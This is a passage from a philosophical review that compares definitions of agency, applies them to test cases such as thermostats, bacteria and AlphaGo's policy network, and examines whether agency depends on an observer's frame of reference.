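Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II. But bang-bang control means switching fully on or fully off, so both names fit the household thermostat. That thermostat belongs in Class II by their criteria. It runs the furnace at both 15 °C and 18 °C, so nobody could infer the temperature from the switch's position. At 20 °C its response depends on whether the furnace was already burning, so it has a simple memory.

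A thermostat ends up in Class I only if the description leaves out why it switches. In Kagan and colleagues' simulation, the "thermostat" alternates between two gains on a regular schedule, whatever its input. This makes it more like the furnace on a timer. (AlphaGo's policy network is awkward for a different reason. It has no memory of earlier positions, as in Class I, but nobody could work out the whole board from its choice of move.)

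Neither of these classes can support agency, so for thermostats the mistake does little harm. The boundary between Class II and Class III matters much more, and it has a similar problem. The plain memristor's response to a given voltage changes as its internal state changes. Kagan and colleagues keep it in Class II because the law governing that state stays the same. But the rule G also stays the same in a Class III system. If we call the current transformation part of the system's state, Z, then

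R_t = f(Z_t, I_t) + ε_t

Z_{t+1} = G(Z_t, R_t),

and neither f nor G ever changes. Choosing a longer list of state variables has turned a system that modifies itself into one with a memory and fixed rules.

The simplified rule for the bacterium shows that this isn't just a trick of notation. For a present food level c and a remembered level m, the tumbling rate is R = m/c, with dm/dt = (c − m)/τ. If m is an internal state, these are fixed laws and the bacterium is in Class II. But m also sets how the cell transforms c into tumbling. Since c = m/R, the second equation is equivalent to

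dm/dt = m(1/R − 1)/τ.

The transformation now changes according to its own current setting and the cell's output, as Class III requires, so the same two equations fit both classes.

Kagan and colleagues could reply that timescale separates a state from a rule. Their adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity much more slowly than its internal state changes, and this difference in speed is a physical fact. The distinction is reasonable, but it is a matter of degree. It would also move a recurrent network with fixed weights into Class II, since nothing about the network changes slowly. A Class III device that had finished adapting would trace a steady loop, so the test result would depend on when someone ran the test. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because they think agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a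 system, but their own classes seem to need at least one choice of that kind.

### Verdicts on the six test cases

In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that the source gives for that kind of system. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions. For Kagan and colleagues, "no" means a system doesn't meet their necessary condition, so it can't be an agent.

| Definition | Falling stone | Candle flame | Watt governor | Thermostat | Bacterium | AlphaGo's policy network |
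| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes (stated) | No |
| Potter and Mitchell | No | In part | No | No | Yes, to a degree (stated) | In part |
| Winning | No | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Barzegar and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vakarelov | No (stated) | No | No | No | Yes (stated) | No |
| Kagan and colleagues | No | Unclear | No | No (stated) | Depends on the description | No |

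The stone is an agent only in what Rovelli calls the wide sense, in which any physical system that affects another is an agent. It is unclear whether the stone is an agent under Barzegar and colleagues' definition, because they say very little about how an electron would categorise anything, and if an electron can, a stone might too.

Definitions that start from energy disagree about whether a flame has any agency. A flame meets Potter and Mitchell's thermodynamic criteria fairly well, but it has no history of selection that would give anything a meaning for it. Potter and Mitchell treat their criteria as dimensions, so a flame can have some degree of agency under their definition. Barandiaran and colleagues require all of their conditions to be met, so a flame is not an agent under theirs.

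Most of the definitions exclude the thermostat, but for different reasons, so an improved thermostat could meet some of them and not others. Suppose a thermostat learns when people are usually at home and changes its own schedule. It now modifies its own processing, so it meets Kagan and colleagues' condition, at least under one description. Barandiaran and colleagues would still exclude it, because the norm comes from the people who want a warm house. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the ordinary thermostat because it compares the temperature with a set value but never weighs how much the difference matters in the situation. A learning thermostat might weigh this if it took account of, say, a sick child at home.

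Barzegar and colleagues' definition includes even a simple thermostat, since the device sorts the air into "cold" and "warm" and acts on the result. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence also count thermostats as agents. It sets those approaches aside and focuses on systems that model the world, compare the consequences of different actions and choose the best. That paper is about the kind of agency people exercise when they deliberate, so part of the disagreement is only about which phenomenon to call "agency".

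AlphaGo's network is a harder case because its training matters. The finished network has an M, which turns positions into moves, but no P to change M when the network plays badly. The training process served as P. Vakarelov's definition suggests much the same answer as Kenton and colleagues' causal test, that any agent here includes the process that shaped the network. The finished network partly meets Potter and Mitchell's criterion of historicity because they count learning, as well as evolution, as a source of meaning. But winning at Go isn't good for the network in the way food is good for a bacterium.

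### Agency without context-sensitivity, and the reverse

Some of these definitions require context-sensitivity. Vakarelov's P must be able to change how M responds to the same input. A Class III system whose transformation has changed will respond differently to at least one input. Barzegar and colleagues do not require context-sensitivity, because a simple reflex can count as an agent's lowest level of activity. Orseau and colleagues' Bayesian test can also favour "agent" for a triangle that has made the same move ten times in the same context.

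It is harder to tell whether Barandiaran and colleagues' definition requires context-sensitivity. A cell that always swam away from a certain poison, whatever its own condition and whatever else was nearby, would seem to be an agent, because it maintains itself, swims under its own power, and survives longer as a result. But Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether reflexes count as agency, since they may work independently of the rest of the organism. If reflexes do count, context-sensitivity isn't necessary. It would still be very common among agents, since even a poison may be worth swimming through if the only food is on the other side.

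Context-sensitivity is not sufficient for agency, as the plain memristor and the ordinary thermostat show. The adaptive memristor is a stronger example, since it has target levels for its own activity and adjusts itself towards them. However, its designers chose those targets, and the device would presumably last just as long if it missed them. Vakarelov's bacterium, by contrast, would harm itself if it digested the nasty nutrient when it was well fed, and would starve if it refused the nutrient when there was nothing else.

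## Whether agency lies in the system or in the description

Two people who agree on a definition of agency can still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, because applying the definition requires choices, such as where the thermostat ends. Abel and colleagues argue that any judgment about whether something is an agent depends on four such choices, one for each condition an agent must meet. They call this set of choices a reference frame.

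### Four conditions and four choices

The conditions come largely from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, with normativity divided into having a goal and adapting to pursue it. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.
2. An observer has to choose where the boundary is.
3. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer considers.
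4. Whether it has a goal depends on what the observer counts as meaningfully pursuing one.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour the observer counts.
6. So whether it is an agent depends on the observer's choices.

The example for the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. It may make sense to count a stick that a person holds as part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it.

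Moving the boundary can also change whether a system's predictions are correct. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, discusses programs that play video games from a shrunken copy of the screen. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program behaves identically either way. In Jiang's simplest example, two situations are equally common, and one gives a reward of 1 point while the other gives nothing. A program that can't distinguish them predicts half a point every time. If the shrinking counts as part of the program, there are two situations and every prediction is wrong by half a point. If it counts as part of the game, there is one situation with a random reward, and half a point is the correct average.

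Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of action by comparing a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings. The wall's movement comes from the ball and its operator, while the bird's movement comes from the bird. Drawing this distinction in general requires a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of their causal test depends on which variables the model includes.

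It is easy to find a goal for anything. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 °C could be described as having the goal of calling for 20 °C, and a rock as having the goal of looking like a rock. The same problem arises in a precise form in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goal from its behaviour. The goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. If every number is zero, all behaviour earns the same total, so this reward function fits anything the system does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. To choose among them, researchers need a further principle, such as a preference for simple rewards.

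Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh on adaptation. He wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. A program with a fixed rule for choosing moves is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

The table applies the four choices to household heating.

| Choice | An option that favours calling it an agent | An option that doesn't |
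| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | The whole house, which keeps its own pipes from freezing | The thermostat alone, which would last just as long in the cold |
| Causal variables | The dial, the metal strip and the switch, so that the thermostat's own setting affects the switch | Only the air temperature and the switch, so that the air seems to do all the work |
| Goal | Any goal that helps someone predict the switch | Only a goal that comes from the system itself |
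| Adaptation | Any change in output when the input changes | Only a change in the rule from inputs to outputs |

An observer who always takes the first option will call the heating an agent, but one who takes the second option just for adaptation will not.

### Whether the choices are arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but their examples give much stronger support to the claim that a choice is necessary. A judgement can require a choice even when some options are better than others.

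Choosing a different boundary may just change which system is being described. If a person weighs 70 kg alone and 71 kg with a stick, that doesn't make weight a matter of perspective, because the two figures are for different things. Similarly, a heated house might be an agent even if its thermostat isn't. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

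The zero reward function is weaker evidence than it looks, because it fits everything only if we assume that the system always takes a best action and ignore how it chooses among equally good ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume instead that a system usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities that depend smoothly on how good each action is. Under this assumption, a reward of zero predicts that the system will pick all its actions equally often, which most systems don't.

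Many reward functions still fit any one pattern of behaviour, because an action may be good in itself or because of where it leads. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in a second, sufficiently different environment removes this ambiguity if the reward is the same in both. Either one reward function fits both environments (apart from an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour), or none does.

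Suppose a mouse picks the right-hand of two doors 73% of the time. In the simplest version of the model, the difference in value between the options is the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit. That unit could come from turning right, from the room behind the right-hand door, or both. If an experimenter swaps the rooms and the mouse then picks each door half the time, the two sources must be worth half a unit each, because they cancel after the swap. The model then predicts that with the same room behind both doors, the mouse will turn right 62% of the time, since only the half unit for turning right is left. If it doesn't, no reward of this kind explains its behaviour.

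Evidence can therefore count against the claim that a system has a particular goal, provided that the observer first assumes something about how the system turns values into choices. That assumption is part of a frame, but it isn't arbitrary, because a failed prediction counts against it too. Abel and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that behaviour observed without intervention doesn't determine the reward.

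A choice of causal model can also be wrong. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which one part, the actor, chooses actions on the advice of another part, the critic. A detailed diagram with two agents and a simpler one with a single agent are both accurate, so the number of agents here depends on the level of detail. But a third diagram, in which only the critic is an agent, would lead an analyst to conclude falsely that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

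The argument also doesn't show that the overall verdict varies for every system. For each condition, Abel and colleagues claim only that different choices change the verdict for "many" or "nearly all" systems, or that such systems exist. A person has goals of their own and changes how they respond to things, so even the table's strict options for goals and adaptation don't rule out a person being an agent. A judgement may need a frame even when all reasonable frames lead to the same answer.

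### Rules that connect frames

A quantity can depend on an arbitrary choice and still be objective. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 km/h while the train travels at 100 km/h. The passenger's velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and neither frame is the correct one. But anyone can convert one figure to the other by adding or subtracting 100. Some quantities are also the same in both frames, such as the passenger's acceleration and the difference between two passengers' velocities. (At speeds close to that of light the conversion is more complicated, but physicists have a rule for that too.)

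Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of perspective. They worry that people will wrongly treat a system as morally responsible, or as deserving moral concern, because it behaves like an agent. As stated, the objection would also count against velocity, which depends on the frame too. The objection would be much stronger if agency had no counterpart to the rule for the train, because two people with different verdicts could not tell whether they really disagreed.

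Abel and colleagues don't provide such a rule. They leave both the formal definition of a frame and the principles for choosing one to future research. Other work contains some partial counterparts of these.

Jiang points out that a program following a fixed policy has the same average total reward wherever the boundary is drawn, although the best possible policy can change with the boundary. Anyone can estimate this average by running the program many times. But it can't show whether the goal is the system's own, because it is calculated from a reward that is already given.

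*Adaptive Control Theory*, in the Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control, starts from a view of adaptation much like Zadeh's, in which adaptivity is a relation between a controller, the thing it controls and a purpose, and every controller is adaptive from some point of view. But once people agree on a point of view, well-defined procedures can determine how adaptive a controller is. For example, an engineer can repeat a task and check whether the controller's errors eventually become small enough and stay small.

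The same article defines a series of standards:

- A potentially adaptive controller can come to perform any one task from a set, as a shoe can adapt to the shape of a foot.
- A compatibly adaptive controller keeps that ability whatever tasks it has already done.
- A jointly adaptive controller also ends up able to do every task in the set without having to adapt again.

A controller that meets one standard also meets the ones before it. Anyone who knows that a controller is jointly adaptive can therefore infer that it is compatibly adaptive, whichever standard they prefer. This rule is weaker than the one for velocities because the inference doesn't work in reverse, but it still connects one observer's verdict with another's.

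*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to choices that an investigator specifies: what counts as outside the system, which large-scale categories to treat as objects, how far ahead to look, and how the system maintains itself. Given these choices, an agent is a system that can stay within safe limits, has categories that remain stable over time, and can affect what happens outside it. The paper denies that this dependence is an arbitrary observer effect, and it compares systems only under matching choices. This makes the comparisons fair, but it doesn't show how results under one set of choices relate to results under another.

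Changing the programming language alters description length by at most a fixed number of bits, so description length seems to offer a true conversion rule. But if general planners count as devices, describing a system as an agent also saves at most a fixed number of bits. A change of language could therefore, in principle, reverse the conclusion about whether the system is an agent, and more data might never resolve the question.

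### Dennett's middle position

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defended what he called a mild realism about beliefs, comparing them with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of matter, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. Dennett also defined the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

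Usefulness depends on people, but a pattern can pass Dennett's test of brevity even if nobody has noticed it. His picture of black bars looks striped to most people. Rewriting its 900 dots as a string of symbols that each stand for four dots makes the stripes very hard to notice, because the bars are ten dots wide. Similarly, expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Dennett held that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that people miss, and that these patterns would have been there all along.

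If agency is a pattern of this kind, someone has to adopt the intentional stance to see it, but adopting the stance doesn't create it.

A critic could object that there are endless ways to divide data into pattern and noise, so far too many patterns count as real under this test. With a long enough dictionary, an observer could translate the vibrations in a rock into a game of chess. But the dictionary would have to list the moves one by one, so it would be about as long as the record of the game. If the dictionary counts as part of the description, the rock fails the test. The chess computer in the Game of Life still passes, because one fixed scheme for reading its moves works for every game it plays.

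Dennett's realism is mild because he thought two conflicting patterns could be equally real. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person's beliefs to temperature scales. Air at 0 °C is also at 32 °F, and this doesn't make temperature unreal. Dennett thought this was a bad analogy because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions. He imagined Brown and Jones each interpreting the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. As an invented example, suppose each predicts the answers to the same 100 yes-or-no questions about her. They agree on 84 and are right on 80 of those. On the other 16, each is right half the time, so each is right 88 times in total. If neither can find a pattern in the cases where the other is right, neither can improve.

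Dennett concluded that there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs Ella really has, which would leave the choice "up to the observer". Someone who examined her brain just before she acted might be able to tell which prediction would succeed, but that would mean switching to the design or physical stance.

This relativity is more serious than that of velocity, because no formula converts Brown's account into Jones's. But both agree that Ella has beliefs and desires, so the example supports relativity about what an agent believes and wants much more than relativity about whether something is an agent.

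### One ant colony, several agents

Each foraging harvester ant follows simple rules, such as tracking scent trails and laying down scent when carrying food. If someone moves the food or blocks a path, the colony adjusts. An economist might describe the colony as a market, in which a strong trail attracts workers to a rich source, like a price signal. A biologist might describe it as a single organism whose cells are ants, and a cognitive scientist might describe it as an information processor whose trails are a kind of memory.

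A sceptic can reply that the ants behave the same way whatever an observer imagines. No ant pays another, and calling the number of workers at a spot the colony's "attention" only renames the number. On this view, the descriptions may suggest useful questions, but they are neither true nor false.

The fact that the ants behave the same way regardless of their observers doesn't prove much. They would also behave the same way if nobody had written equations for how scent spreads, and that doesn't make the equations a matter of perspective. The complaint about "attention" is stronger. If the market description predicts only that more ants take stronger trails, it just renames something the observer already knew. To add anything, it would have to predict something new, such as how the colony will divide its workers when one food source starts to run out.

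A well-known illusion gives an example of a description with no such content. People who stare at a regular grid of identical dots see clusters form, dissolve and re-form, but these clusters don't help anyone predict the colour of the next dot. The bars in Dennett's picture do help with prediction, since someone who has seen the top half can predict most of the bottom half.

*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares descriptions of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist can model it as a network of tubes, each of which returns to a set density and exchanges material with its neighbours. This model has no memory of earlier trials, so it predicts that the slime mould won't improve with practice. Developmental biologists treat each region of the slime mould as a small agent with its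 own goals, and expect the organism to cope with new disturbances. Many cognitive scientists would deny that it is an agent, because it has no working memory and doesn't represent its goals.

Hallgren concludes that attributing agency means choosing a compressed model for the predictions someone needs, not discovering an inherent property. The slime mould example doesn't support the second part of this conclusion. Researchers' choice of model doesn't affect whether the slime mould improves with practice. If it does improve, the model without memory is wrong about that for every researcher. How well a model works for a given researcher depends on both the system and the researcher, as with Levin's persuadability.

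### What each side would have to show

To show that agency lies in the description, a relativist needs two frames that do equally well by an agreed standard, such as predicting behaviour in new situations, but disagree about whether the same system is an agent. Pointing out that observers make choices isn't enough. The example of the rock that wants to convince everyone it is a rock doesn't meet this requirement either, because ascribing that goal to the rock adds no new predictions.

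A realist needs a test that gives the same answer for any reasonable boundary, set of variables and timescale, or a reason to think that the system itself determines these. A cell builds its own membrane, which is a promising start for the boundary. Kagan and colleagues' classes are less promising, because a longer list of state variables can move a bacterium from one class to another. Defenders of Dennett's position also need to say how much computing an observer may do and what the observer wants to predict, because whether the intentional stance is worth adopting depends on both.

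Realism about agency may be easier to defend if it is limited to how systems rank. In special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, but they all agree on the order if one event could have caused the other. Observers using different frames for agency might likewise disagree about where agency begins but agree about which of two systems is closer to being an agent.

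The definitions compared earlier seem to agree on how to rank some pairs of systems by agency. None of them ranks a falling stone above a bacterium. They probably disagree about a bacterium and AlphaGo's policy network. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition ranks the bacterium higher because it maintains itself and the network doesn't. Orseau and colleagues' method might well reverse the order, because two short equations summarise how the bacterium responds to a chemical, while the only short description of the network is that it wants to win at Go.
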